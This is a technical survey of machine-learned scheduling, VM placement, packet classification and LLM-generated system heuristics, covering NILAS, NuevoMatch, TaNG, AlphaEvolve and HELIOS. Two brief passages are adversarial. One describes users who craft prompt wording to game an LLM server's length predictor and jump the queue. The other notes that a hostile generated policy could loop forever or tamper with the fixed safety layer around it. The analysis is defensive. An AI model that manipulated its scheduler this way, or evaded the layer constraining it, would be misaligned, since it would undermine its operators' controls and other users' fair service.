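LAVA has four lifetime classes: under 1 hour, 1 to 10 hours, 10 to 100 hours and 100 to 1,000 hours. Suppose a VM with a predicted lifetime of 50 hours goes to an empty host. The host is now open in the third class, and it accepts other VMs of that class until 90% of its processors or memory are in use. After that, it accepts only VMs from lower classes, which should last less than 10 hours. Since the classes differ by a factor of ten, even a large error in predicting the lifetime of one of these shorter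 VMs is unlikely to keep the host occupied longer than the third-class VMs would.

When the last of the host's original VMs ends, LAVA moves the host down to the second class. It then treats any remaining VMs as the originals and fills new gaps with VMs from the lowest class. If the host is still occupied when its deadline passes, at least one prediction was too short, and LAVA moves the host up a class instead. A host moved from the third class to the fourth can then accept VMs of up to 100 hours. LAVA thus corrects its estimate for the host without identifying which prediction was wrong.

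The third algorithm, LARS, sets the order in which VMs are moved when Google clears a host for maintenance or to create more empty hosts. Borg can move running VMs to other hosts with only seconds of interruption, but it moves just a few at a time. LARS starts with the VM that has the longest predicted time left, so some of the shorter-lived VMs end before their turn and don't need to be moved.

### Production results and simulated results

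Only NILAS runs in production, although the *LAVA* paper calls the whole approach LAVA and its abstract describes that approach as running in production. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025), Google's later account, attributes the production results to NILAS and describes the figures for LAVA and LARS as simulation results.

Google introduced NILAS in stages. In the first pools of hosts, it applied NILAS to half the hosts and kept the old algorithm on the other half. It then switched whole pools and compared them with a statistical forecast of what would have happened without the change. Finally, it extended NILAS to all its datacenters for one family of VMs. The pilots covered two families, C2 and E2. C2 gives each VM a fixed part of the host, while E2 is a cheaper type in which VMs share unused resources.

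| Stage | Comparison | Increase in empty hosts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| C2, first pool | Other half of the pool | 2.3 |
| C2, second pool | Other half of the pool | 2.7 |
| C2, third pool | Other half of the pool | 9.2 |
| C2, whole pool | Forecast | 4.9 (95% interval 0.5 to 9.2) |
| E2, whole pool | Forecast | 6.1 (95% interval 1.9 to 10.0) |
| One VM family, all datacenters | Fleet data during the rollout | 4 |

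The split pools provide the strongest evidence, because both halves had the same workload at the same time. The gains differed by a factor of four between pools, so an operator could not predict the gain in a new pool from any one of them. The whole-pool tests are less precise, but they rule out splitting the pools as the cause of the gains. In the C2 whole-pool test, NILAS also reduced *stranded* resources (free capacity that no new VM can use) by about 3% for processors and 2% for memory.

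The simulations replayed seven weeks of requests from 24 C2 pools. Compared with Google's earlier algorithm, LAVA increased the share of empty hosts by an average of 6.5 percentage points, NILAS by 6.1, and Google's reconstruction of two-class Lifetime Alignment by 5.0. LARS reduced VM moves by 4.3% in one month-long simulation and 4.6% in another, but both assumed perfect knowledge of every lifetime, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

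Most of the simulated gain thus came from single predictions. Ling and colleagues attribute the advantage of NILAS over Lifetime Alignment to its repeated predictions, and they point out that NILAS also gained more when both had perfect predictions, 9.5 points compared with 7.5. But perfect predictions leave nothing to correct, so that difference must have another cause, probably the finer time scale of NILAS. A version of NILAS without repeated predictions performed consistently worse than the full version, which is better evidence that they help.

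### A model inside the scheduler

Microsoft's predictions come from separate servers, with a median delay of 7 milliseconds when the answer is not cached. Google first considered the same arrangement, but its prediction servers would have run on Borg, and Borg would have depended on them to place VMs. A failure in either could have brought down the other, so Google compiled the model into the scheduler.

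A prediction there takes a median of 9 microseconds, about 780 times less. Even 100 new predictions for one placement add less than a millisecond, so the scheduler can practically keep updating its estimates. In the largest zones the predictions still became a bottleneck, so the scheduler stores each host's expected end time and recalculates it when a VM arrives or leaves, when that time passes, or after a set interval. This addresses the delay in decisions that made neural networks unusable in network cards. New versions of the model are released gradually, like any other change to Borg's code.

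Distribution shift still affects lifetime prediction. Ling and colleagues found that their model's accuracy was still high a month after training, but they retrain it about once a month to keep it high. They attribute the decline in accuracy over time to new workloads and changes in existing ones. Barbalho and colleagues retrained their model every week during testing and also saw its performance fall as the training data aged. The decline was gradual in both systems, and neither paper reports a test with a sudden, large change in the workload.

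Google started the project in 2020 and soon had early simulations running, but NILAS reached production only in early 2024. Most of that time went into making it fit for production. Engineers insisted on a model whose decisions they could explain, which was one reason for choosing decision trees. Monitoring during one early deployment showed that the scheduler was calling the model incorrectly, a bug that measuring the model's accuracy would not have exposed.

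### Consistency and robustness

Measured gains do not show how bad the result could be if the predictions were completely wrong, but theorists have answered this question for a simpler problem, in which one machine has to run n jobs that are all waiting at the start. The scheduler can pause and resume jobs without penalty, but it learns a job's length only when the job ends. The goal is to minimize the sum of all completion times. For jobs of 1 and 10 hours, the sum is 1 + 11 = 12 hours if the short job runs first and 10 + 11 = 21 hours if the long job runs first. Running the shortest job first is always optimal, but it requires knowing the lengths.

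When nothing is known about job lengths, *round robin* has the best guarantee. It gives every unfinished job an equal share of the machine, and the sum of completion times is never more than twice the optimum. If n jobs each take one hour, for example, round robin finishes them all at hour n, for a total of n², while running them one by one gives a total of n(n + 1)/2.

The *consistency* of an algorithm that uses predictions is the highest possible ratio of its objective value to the optimum when the predictions are right, and its *robustness* is the same ratio when they may be arbitrarily wrong. Running jobs strictly in the predicted order has a consistency of 1, the best possible, but no finite robustness. Suppose there are 99 jobs of one minute and one of 1,000 minutes, and the prediction puts the long job first. The total completion time is then about 17 times the optimum, and a longer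 job would raise the ratio further.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first published in 2018) combines the two approaches in Preferential Round Robin. The machine uses a share λ of its processing capacity for the unfinished job with the shortest predicted length and divides the remaining 1 − λ equally among all unfinished jobs.

The equal shares provide the robustness. They amount to round robin at a speed of 1 − λ, which increases its cost by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), and the extra work on some jobs can only make them finish sooner. If OPT is the optimal cost, then for any predictions

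cost ≤ 2/(1 − λ) · OPT.

The same argument for the other share gives a consistency of 1/λ. Kumar and colleagues also prove a better bound. Number the jobs from shortest to longest, with lengths x₁ to xₙ. In the optimal schedule, job k delays itself and the n − k jobs after it, so

OPT = Σ (n − k + 1) · xₖ.

If the predicted order is right, the jobs also finish in this order under Preferential Round Robin. The only extra cost comes from work on longer jobs while shorter ones are still waiting. While job k is the preferred one, it runs at a speed of at least λ, so this phase lasts no longer than xₖ/λ. During the phase, the machine divides a share 1 − λ of its time equally among the n − k + 1 unfinished jobs. Work on the job i places behind job k delays i jobs, and the average of i over the unfinished jobs is (n − k)/2. The phase therefore adds at most

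(xₖ/λ) · (1 − λ) · (n − k)/2

to the cost. Adding this up over all jobs gives at most (1 − λ)/(2λ) · OPT, so in total

cost ≤ (1 + λ)/(2λ) · OPT.

With λ = 0.8, 80% of the machine's effort follows the predicted order. The simple bound gives a consistency of 1/0.8 = 1.25, the better one gives 1.8/1.6 = 1.125, and the robustness is 2/0.2 = 10. The total completion time is therefore at most 12.5% above the optimum when the predictions are correct, and at most ten times the optimum when they are wrong. In the example with the 1,000-minute job, each one-minute job receives only 0.2% of the machine and takes 500 minutes, so the total is 8.4 times the optimum, compared with 1.8 times for plain round robin. With λ = 0.5, the consistency is 1.5 and the robustness is 4.

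This trade-off is far from the best possible. Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, determined the exact limit for algorithms that make no random choices. For any robustness R above 2, the best consistency is

c(R) = R · (1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R+2))).

For R = 10, the consistency is about 1.01, compared with 1.125 for Preferential Round Robin. An operator who accepts a consistency of 1.125 can have a robustness of about 3.3 instead of 10.

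Their algorithm compares its objective value so far with the optimal value if every unfinished job ended at that moment, and it keeps the ratio at or below R. Every deterministic R-robust algorithm must do this, because the jobs might all end then. As long as the ratio allows, the algorithm works only on the job that the prediction puts first. Preferential Round Robin always divides the same fraction of the machine among the jobs, even when the risk is low.

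Li, Christianson and Li (2026) independently came close to the same limit in *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, with an algorithm that switches to round robin at the first wrong prediction. Benomar and Perchet object that predicted lengths are never exactly right, so in practice the algorithm would nearly always run as round robin. Li and colleagues also offer a version that tolerates small errors but has a slightly weaker worst-case guarantee.

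In simulations with 100 jobs and R = 3, Benomar and Perchet's algorithm did 3% to 9% worse than the optimum when predictions were accurate. With very poor predictions and a few extremely long jobs, it did worse than Preferential Round Robin, though still within its guarantee. Consistency and robustness describe performance only under perfect predictions and the worst possible ones, respectively. Real predictions fall between these extremes, and it is still unknown whether the algorithm's performance degrades smoothly across that range.

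None of these bounds applies directly to VMs, which an allocator cannot pause or divide among hosts. For VM placement, Barbalho and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified algorithm that gives each lifetime class its own hosts. If all predictions are within constant factors of the true lifetimes, the algorithm's result is worse than the optimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of μ, the ratio of the longest lifetime to the shortest. Without predictions, the factor must grow in proportion to μ. For lifetimes from one minute to 30 days, μ is 43,200 and its base-2 logarithm is about 15. The proof does not cover arbitrarily wrong predictions or DPBFR, the rule Microsoft deployed. DPBFR and NILAS limit the harm from wrong predictions by giving predictions little influence, but neither has a proven bound.

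### Ordering language-model requests by predicted length

Scheduling requests to a language model is closer to the theoretical problem. A model produces its answer one *token*, or word fragment, at a time, and nobody knows in advance how many it will need. If the server handles requests in order of arrival, short answers can get stuck behind long ones. Several systems therefore predict the length of each answer and start with the requests predicted to have the shortest answers.

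*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) argues that a single predicted length is the wrong target, because the model picks tokens partly at random and the same request can produce answers of very different lengths. In a test with 1,000 prompts and 100 answers to each, the length that only one answer in ten exceeded was on average 4.6 times the median. The paper's scheduler, TIE, therefore uses a small language model to predict a probability distribution from the text of the request. It ranks requests by the score

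E[L] + β · E[L | L is among the longest 10%],

where L is the length of the answer, and lower scores go first. The weight β rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the queue grows, since a long answer then holds up more requests.

Suppose request A has an average length of 300 tokens, and the longest tenth of its possible lengths averages 320. Request B averages only 250, but its longest tenth averages 1,500. Ranking by average length would put B first. With β = 0.1, the scores are 332 for A and 400 for B, so A goes first. In a long queue with β = 0.5, the gap widens, with scores of 460 for A and 1,000 for B.

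A request with a high score could wait forever while shorter ones keep arriving. TIE prevents this by reducing a waiting request's score by 10% every 30 seconds, so after five minutes the score is about a third of its original value. In benchmark tests, TIE reduced the delay per token by a factor of 2.31 compared with the best alternative. It increased throughput by a factor of 1.42 when generating large amounts of text offline.

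TRAIL, an earlier system, uses the language model's internal activations to update its length prediction after every token, much as Google updates its estimates for running VMs. The updates correct early mistakes, but frequent predictions and interruptions take time. *Jumping the Line* (2026) studies a security problem in TRAIL. The user's text determines the predicted length, which determines the user's place in the queue, so a user who found wording that lowers the prediction could move ahead of others.

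Other designers avoid predicting the length of the answer. The scheduler in *Multi-Layer Scheduling for MoE-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts requests by the length of the prompt, which is known exactly, and gives priority to any request that has waited too long. Even a perfect length prediction would not be enough for diffusion language models, a newer kind of model that produces text in blocks and refines each block over several rounds. *DWISE* (2026) points out that the number of rounds varies from block to block, so two answers of the same length can take different amounts of work.

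## Learned packet classification

A VM allocator can tolerate some wrong predictions, but a packet classifier must find the correct rule for every packet. Most learned classifiers therefore use the model only to speed up the search, and select the rule by exact comparison.

### The task and the standard methods

A classifier holds a list of rules, each with a priority, an action and a condition for every header field. The condition may be an exact value, a range, or a *prefix*, which fixes the first bits of an address and leaves the rest open. If a packet matches several rules, the one with the highest priority applies. Rules usually cover five fields (two addresses, two ports and the protocol), but the small firewall below uses only two.

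| Rule | Priority | Source address | Destination port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (highest) | 10.1.7.x | 80–89 | Block |
| B | 2 | 10.1.x.x | 0–1023 | Allow |
| C | 3 | 10.2.x.x | 443 | Allow |
| D | 4 | Any | Any | Block |

A packet from 10.1.7.20 to port 80 matches A, B and D, so the firewall blocks it under rule A. A packet from 10.1.9.20 to the same port matches only B and D, so the firewall lets it through.

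Checking the rules one by one works for four rules but is far too slow for the hundreds of thousands that a virtual switch in a datacenter may hold. Special memory chips can compare a packet with every rule at once, but they are expensive and use a lot of power. Software classifiers mostly use decision trees or hash tables.

A decision tree splits the space of possible headers into regions until each contains only a few rules. Suppose the first split separates addresses below 10.2.0.0 from the rest. The classifier then compares packets below the split only with rules A, B and D, and packets above it only with C and D. Rule D spans both sides, so the tree stores it twice. In a large tree, such copies can take up most of the memory.

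The main hash-table method, *tuple space search*, groups rules by the lengths of their prefixes. Rule A fixes 24 bits of the source address, B and C fix 16 each, and D fixes none, so grouping by source prefix length gives this firewall three tables. The classifier shortens the packet's address to each table's length, looks it up, checks the other fields of any rule it finds, and keeps the best match. Adding a rule is easy, but each new combination of prefix lengths adds another table to search.

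In the worst case, no method can be both fast and compact. *Neural Packet Classification* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) cites a geometric result for n rules over d fields, where d is more than 3. If lookup time grows only with log n, memory must grow with nᵈ. If memory grows only with n, lookup time must grow with (log n)ᵈ⁻¹. For 100,000 rules and five fields, ignoring constant factors, the first case requires 10²⁵ units of memory and the second about 76,000 steps per packet, not much better than checking all 100,000 rules. Real rule sets are more regular than the worst case, and heuristics exploit this.

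Large rule sets also overflow the fastest memory. A processor core reads its own small caches quickly, but the larger cache it shares with other cores can take up to 90 cycles to respond, and main memory takes longer. Each step of a lookup depends on the previous one, so the processor cannot fetch the data in advance. *A Computational Approach to Packet Classification* (Rashelbach, Rottenstreich and Silberstein, 2020) tested three leading methods. With 100,000 rules, two of them no longer fitted in a core's 1-megabyte cache, and with 500,000 rules none did.

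### NeuroCuts: learning to build the tree

Tree-building heuristics choose each split using simple statistics, such as the number of distinct ranges in a field. But the value of a split becomes clear only once the tree is complete. Reinforcement learning is suited to such delayed outcomes. NeuroCuts, by Liang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to build a tree for a specific set of rules.

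At each node, the network receives the boundaries of that node's region but nothing about the rest of the tree. It then chooses an action. A *cut* divides the range of one field into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 parts, with a branch for each. A *partition* divides the rules into groups, for example by separating the rules that span most of a field, and gives each group its own subtree. A packet follows only one branch of a cut, but the classifier has to search every group of a partition. If t is the time spent at the node and T₁, T₂, … are the lookup times of the subtrees, the total time is

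T = t + max(T₁, T₂, …) for a cut,

T = t + T₁ + T₂ + … for a partition.

With t = 1 and two subtrees that take 3 and 5 steps, a cut takes 6 steps and a partition takes 9. A partition can still be worthwhile because it avoids copying wide rules like D into many branches. Once the tree is complete, each decision receives the reward

−(c · T + (1 − c) · S),

where T and S are the lookup time and memory of the subtree below it, and c sets how much speed matters relative to memory.

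On 36 rule sets from ClassBench, a standard generator of artificial rules, the fastest NeuroCuts trees had a median lookup time 18% lower than the best of four heuristics for each rule set, and they beat all four in 70% of cases. Lookup time was measured as tree depth, which leaves out the effects of caches. When Liang and colleagues optimized for memory instead, the trees were 40% smaller at the median than those of the heuristic EffiCuts, but 26% larger than those of CutSplit.

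Even a policy that chooses bad cuts produces a correct tree, though a deep or large one. The code that carries out a cut copies each rule into every branch whose region the rule touches. Each leaf therefore contains every rule that could match a packet arriving there, and the classifier compares the packet with all of them. Changes in traffic cannot make the result wrong or take a lookup beyond the depth of the tree, which operators can measure before they install it.

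Liang and colleagues considered having a neural network predict the matching rule directly, but rejected the idea because training cannot guarantee a correct answer. Checking the answer would also take a lot of computation, because even if the predicted rule matches the packet, the classifier must still determine whether another matching rule has a higher priority.

### NuevoMatch: a prediction with a proven error bound

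NuevoMatch, which Rashelbach and colleagues introduced in 2020, runs neural networks on every packet. It adapts an idea from *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), which proposed replacing database indexes with models. A model can learn roughly where each key is in a sorted array, and a short search around the predicted position finds the record. The original method is guaranteed to find only the keys it was trained on. Packet classification rules cover ranges, so extending that guarantee to them would require training on every combination of values, which is impractical. For example, a single rule for 256 addresses, 91 ports and two protocols covers 46,592 combinations.

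NuevoMatch first sorts the rules into groups whose members do not overlap in one chosen field. In the firewall above, A and C can form a group because their address ranges are separate, but B overlaps A, and D overlaps everything. NuevoMatch trains models only for large groups and leaves the other rules, called the *remainder*, to an ordinary classifier. With 500,000 ClassBench rules, two groups covered 98.8% of the rules on average, but with 1,000 rules they covered only 28.9%.

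For each group, NuevoMatch stores the rules in order and trains neural networks, each with eight hidden neurons, to predict a rule's position. The networks run in up to three stages. Each stage's output determines which network to use in the next, and the last stage's output gives the position. For half a million rules, the networks take up about 35 kilobytes.

The error bound depends on the shape of these networks' output. The hidden neurons only add, multiply and replace negative numbers with zero, so a graph of the output against the key consists of straight segments joined end to end. Along each segment, the distance from a fixed position is greatest at one of the two ends.

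Suppose the predicted position rises in a straight line from 400 to 420 as the key goes from 1,000 to 2,000. The rule at position 405 covers the keys up to 1,499, and the rule at position 406 covers the rest. For the first rule, the rounded-down predictions run from 400 to 409 and are wrong by at most 5. For the second, they run from 410 to 420 and are wrong by at most 14. Four calculations have thus covered all 1,001 keys. NuevoMatch does this for every line segment and obtains a number ε such that

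|predicted position − true position| ≤ ε

for every possible key, including keys that never appeared in training. This is a small and easy case of the formal verification of neural networks.

If ε is 16 and the model predicts position 412, any matching rule in the group must be in one of the 33 positions from 396 to 428. The rules are in order, so a binary search needs at most six comparisons. NuevoMatch then checks the packet against the rule's other fields, repeats the process for the other groups and the remainder, and returns the highest-priority match.

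A less accurate model has a larger error bound ε and needs a longer search, but the lookup returns the same rule. If the bound is too large, NuevoMatch retrains the network on more samples, and if that fails, the operator can accept a larger bound. The added delay is small. Finding a rule took 40 nanoseconds when the prediction was exact, and 75 to 80 nanoseconds with search distances of 64 to 256 positions. The proof treats keys as real numbers, but the software uses single-precision arithmetic, so programmers still have to make sure that rounding cannot push a prediction outside the bound.

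Rashelbach and colleagues compared NuevoMatch with three other classifiers on one processor core, using twelve ClassBench rule sets of 500,000 rules each. In each comparison, NuevoMatch used the competing classifier for the rules its learned models did not cover.

| Compared with | Throughput | Reduction in index memory |
|---|---|---|
| CutSplit (decision tree) | 2.4 times as high | 4.9-fold |
| NeuroCuts (learned decision tree) | 2.6 times as high | 8-fold |
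| TupleMerge (hash tables) | 1.6 times as high | 82-fold |

With 10,000 rules or fewer, the learned classifier's throughput was the same as the older methods' or lower, because those methods already fit in the fastest caches. The classifier's advantage also shrank when a few flows made up most of the traffic, since the caches held the rules those flows needed.

### Correct but slow: rule updates in a software switch

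A classifier with these guarantees can still fail if lookups take longer than the interval between packets, because the queue then grows until the switch drops packets. Frequent rule changes are one cause of slow lookups. NuevoMatch can delete a rule immediately, but it has to put new or altered rules in the remainder until the next training run, and lookups slow down as the remainder grows.

This was a serious obstacle when Rashelbach, Rottenstreich and Silberstein added NuevoMatch to Open vSwitch, a software switch that many cloud providers use, in *Scaling Open vSwitch with a Computational Cache* (2022). Open vSwitch's fast path looks up each packet in a cache using tuple space search. If it finds no match, a slow path searches the full rule list and adds a cache entry for similar packets. Cache entries cannot overlap, so a few rules can produce a very large number of entries.

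This design has sudden slowdowns even without learning. In one test, adding 60 rules to an existing 500 forced the switch to delete about 104,000 of its 144,000 cache entries. Tens of thousands of packets then went to the slow path, and throughput took several seconds to recover. An attacker can also cause a slowdown. *On the Feasibility and Enhancement of the Tuple Space Explosion Attack* (2020) describes how, under certain rules, a few hundred well-chosen packets can create hundreds of hash tables in the cache. Unused entries last 10 seconds, so sending packets at a low rate is enough to keep the tables in place and make the switch practically unusable.

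The original NuevoMatch trained far too slowly to keep up with the cache. If U random updates hit a set of R rules, the expected number of rules still covered by the model is

R · e^(−U/R).

With about 100,000 entries in the cache, training took 270 seconds, and about 6,700 new entries arrived every second. By the end of a training run, U/R would be almost 18 and the model would cover almost nothing. The 2022 version, NuevoMatchUP, trains on that many entries in half a second, after which the model would still cover about 97%. It trains faster partly because its code is faster and partly because it predicts the position of a bucket of up to 40 rules instead of a single rule. This makes the models smaller, though the classifier has to check every rule in the bucket.

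Rashelbach and colleagues tried two designs. The first used NuevoMatchUP to speed up the cache, which increased throughput by a factor of 1.9 on average with 500,000 rules. The second removed the cache and matched packets directly against the full rule list, which increased throughput by a factor of 12.3, largely because no packet had to take the slow path. But its throughput ranged from 159 times the original on one rule set to 0.7 times on another, where the traffic was so repetitive that the ordinary cache worked well. The tests replayed real traffic traces between two machines, with headers altered to match artificial rules.

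In the second design, operators also have to choose when updates take effect. New rules can go into the remainder immediately, but adding many slows lookups. When 10,000 rules arrived together, throughput fell by up to 13% for 150 milliseconds. Alternatively, the switch can keep using the old list until training finishes. Lookups then stay fast but are correct only for the old rules, so a rule meant to stop an attack takes effect late.

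### Faster classifiers since 2025

Rules that overlap heavily are difficult for NuevoMatch because few of them can share a group. In *TaNG*, Liao, Qian and colleagues (2026) generated twelve sets of 512,000 rules with a newer version of ClassBench. On one set, NuevoMatch's models covered only 0.81% of the rules, so nearly every lookup depended on the ordinary classifier. NeuTree, a design from 2025, covers all rules by dividing a field into intervals and copying each rule into every interval it touches. This brings back the duplication problem of decision trees. Liao and colleagues measured a replication rate above 80% on four of the twelve sets.

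Their own system, TaNG, avoids both problems. It keeps the hash tables of tuple space search and trains one larger neural network to predict which table holds the right rule. With the network on a graphics processor, TaNG classified an average of 11 million packets per second, 12 times as many as NuevoMatch and 9 times as many as NeuTree on the same hardware. It was also about 3.5 times as fast as DBTable, a hash-based method without learning. But DBTable ran on a single processor thread and was still faster than NuevoMatch and NeuTree with the graphics processor.

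TaNG is fast, but it needs 67 bytes of memory per rule, compared with 9 for NuevoMatch. It also processes packets in batches of 8,192. At 11 million packets per second, a batch takes about 0.7 milliseconds to fill, so its first packets wait that long before classification starts. Liao and colleagues measured throughput, which does not reflect this delay.

More importantly, TaNG does not guarantee the right answer. The network chose the correct table for 96.5% of packets on average. If the chosen table contains no match, TaNG searches the other tables, which corrects nearly all the errors. But if the chosen table contains a lower-priority match, TaNG accepts it. In the firewall above, a packet from 10.1.7.20 to port 80 should match rule A. If the network picks the table that holds B and C, TaNG finds B and lets the packet through.

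TaNG's final accuracy was at least 99.99% on every rule set. On the worst set, 7 packets in 100,000 got the wrong rule, or about 700 every second at 10 million packets per second. An attacker who found such a packet could send it repeatedly, so a low average error rate does little to protect a firewall. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that TaNG is unsuitable where correctness is strictly required, and they plan to add a check. They also tested rule changes by replacing 2,000 of 256,000 rules every half hour. Without retraining, throughput eventually fell by 39%. It recovered with retraining, but they do not report how many packets got the wrong rule in the meantime.

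Tuple space search is still the usual method in software switches, and *Synapse* (2025), a paper on match tables in programmable hardware, describes it as the method Open vSwitch uses. The published tests of NuevoMatch, NuevoMatchUP and TaNG all took place on laboratory machines.

### Guessing what traffic is for

*Traffic classification* is the separate task of inferring which application produced a flow, or whether the flow is part of an attack. The right answer is a fact about the sender that the packets may not reveal, whereas in packet classification the operator's rule list defines the right answer.

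Traffic classifiers therefore rely on statistics. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a typical design, in which a measurement system keeps a table of active flows and updates figures for each, such as its packet count and the time of its last packet. A model then estimates the traffic type from these figures. If two flows are assigned the same place in the table, the system commonly discards the older record, so the model may have to classify a flow from only some of its packets.

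Some of these models are decision trees, like those of NeuroCuts, but their final nodes contain predictions instead of rules to check. *SPLIDT* (2026) runs such trees on switches for millions of flows and measures success by accuracy on recorded datasets. Distribution shift can lower that accuracy, for example when a new version of an application sends packets in a different pattern, and comparing the output with a rule list can't reveal the errors. An operator who lets such a model decide which requests get through also depends on the software around it, as an outage at the internet company Cloudflare involving a traffic-scoring model showed.

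## Scheduling and network rules written by language models

LMTE runs a language model for every decision. Other systems use one only during development, to write a decision rule as code.

### The search loop

Engineers start with a working program and mark the part that the model may change, such as the function that ranks machines for a job. They also write an *evaluator*, usually a simulator that replays recorded workloads and returns a score. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), then searches for a better program. In each round, it builds a prompt from the task description and several earlier programs with their scores. A language model proposes edits to one of these programs. The evaluator runs the edited version on quick tests first, then on harder ones if the results are promising. AlphaEvolve stores the program with its score and uses good programs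 as examples in later prompts.

Like reinforcement learning, the search needs only a score for each candidate. This suits programs, because their text has no gradient. When the budget runs out or the scores stop improving, engineers read the highest-scoring program and decide whether to install it.

### AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg

Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve a ranking rule in Borg, the cluster manager that also runs NILAS. The rule scores the machines that pass Borg's filters, and Borg picks the one with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, the score is

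−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms sum to 2 when c = m and to more otherwise, so the rule favours machines whose free processors and memory are in the same proportion as the job's request. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes. Machine A has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 8 cores and 128 gigabytes free, so the shares are 0.5 and 0.125 and the score is −4.875. Choosing B would leave 112 gigabytes of memory with only 4 cores to use it, and much of that memory could end up stranded. The first two terms favour machines with more room. Machine C, with 16 cores and 64 gigabytes free, scores −2.5, which is higher than A's score, whereas a best-fit rule would choose A because it leaves less unused space.

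An engineer can work all this out from the formula and also see that it would divide by zero for a job that requested no processor capacity, so the surrounding code has to exclude that case.

Novikov and colleagues scored the candidates in a simulator, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity across Google's datacenters. The winner then beat the existing rule on recent data that the search had not used, and Google installed it on the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025), gives the same figure for Google's resources worldwide and adds that the rule had been in production for over a year.

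The figure is an average, and Google has not published how it separated the rule's effect from other changes or whether some clusters did worse. It did publish tests of NILAS on two halves of the same pool. Still, the rule ran on the whole fleet for over a year, so it handled many workloads that were in none of the snapshots.

Novikov and colleagues chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning. They report that the code was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, and, without giving figures, that it performed better. The rule cannot make an illegal placement, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already approved. They call its decisions "effectively correct by construction", which means that the placements are legal, not that they are good.

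A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure but gave no new figure for the Borg rule. It reported that the system found better cache replacement policies in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. New rules for reorganizing stored data in Spanner, Google's database, reduced the data written per request by 20%.

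### PolicySmith: a rule for each workload

*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating a separate rule for each combination of workload, hardware and goal, whereas Google wanted one rule for its whole fleet. The paper's system, PolicySmith, adds to the loop a *checker* that rejects code breaking stated limits and sends the error messages back to the model.

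The main experiment by Dwivedula and colleagues was on caching. A full cache has to evict an object, preferably one that nobody will request again soon. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote functions that give each object a priority based on its size, its age, how often users had requested it, and a record of recent evictions. The cache evicts the object with the lowest priority. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote 25 candidate functions, and the best two so far served as examples for the next round. The evaluator measured how often requested objects were missing from the cache, using a single recorded trace of storage requests. The researchers repeated this for eight traces, at a total cost of about $7 for the language model.

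Each of the eight rules matched or beat all 14 existing algorithms on the trace used to produce it, but results varied widely across all the traces in the same dataset. The four rules from the CloudPhysics dataset beat every existing algorithm on 48%, 42%, 31% and 14% of its 105 traces. The four from a Microsoft dataset did so on 64%, 57%, 57% and 21% of its 14 traces.

Dwivedula and colleagues conclude that the rules do not overfit to a single trace. Beating 14 rivals at once is a hard test. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, compared 17 existing algorithms on CloudPhysics traces, and none was the best on even half of them. But the earlier paper's procedure produced both a rule that won on 48% of traces and one that won on only 14%, and the weaker rule's score on its own trace did not predict how rarely it would win on others. On average,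 the best generated rule for each dataset came second to GDSF, an algorithm from 1998.

The published winner is about 20 lines long. It starts with 20 points for each earlier request, subtracts the object's age divided by 300 and its size divided by 500, and then adds or removes points under various conditions. The calculation is easy to follow, but the only reason for dividing by 300 rather than 400 is that this version scored well on one trace. Borg's rule has no such constants, so it can't be fitted as closely to the peculiarities of past workloads.

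The second experiment tested whether a model could write congestion control code for the Linux kernel, where a bug can crash the whole machine. The kernel's own verifier, which blocks unsafe programs from loading, checked the code. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed at the first attempt and another 19 after the model received the error messages. Common mistakes were using floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel forbids, and failing to check for division by zero. Dwivedula and colleagues then ran the accepted programs on an emulated link of 12 megabits per second. Average queueing delay ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds and link use from 23% to 98%, so passing the safety checks did not guarantee efficient use of the link.

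### HELIOS: a fixed layer around the generated policy

*HELIOS* (Ding and Wang, 2026) generates policies for running services across the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The policy can rent machines at full price or use *spot capacity*, which costs up to 89% less but which the provider can take back at any time. In the score, five minutes of downtime counts as a loss of $5 for a premium service and $0.50 for a standard one. Asking a language model to make every decision for 200 services would cost an estimated $500 to $1,000 a day, more than the machines themselves.

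A HELIOS policy decides which waiting service to place first, how to rank the available machines, and which running services to move, but it does not carry out these decisions. Fixed, hand-written code prepares the policy's options and filters its proposals. Ding and Wang list four guarantees that they say hold for any policy, even a hostile one.

| Guarantee | How the fixed layer enforces it |
|---|---|
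| No premium service is placed on spot capacity | It removes spot machines from the list before the policy ranks it |
| At most 5% of services move in each five-minute step | It keeps the count itself and cuts off the list of proposed moves |
| Every service fits its machine's unreserved capacity when placed | It checks the capacity before offering the machine |
| Every step finishes | It catches errors in the policy and treats them as "no proposal" |

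The first three guarantees hold because the policy can only reorder or propose, as with Borg's rule. They still depend on the layer being free of bugs. In an early version of the simulator, an accounting error let several moving services pile up on one machine, and Ding and Wang had to fix it and repeat their experiments. The fourth guarantee is weaker than Ding and Wang state. A policy stuck in an endless loop produces no error to catch, so the step would never finish unless the operator also set a time limit. A hostile program might also alter the layer's own variables if both ran in the same process.

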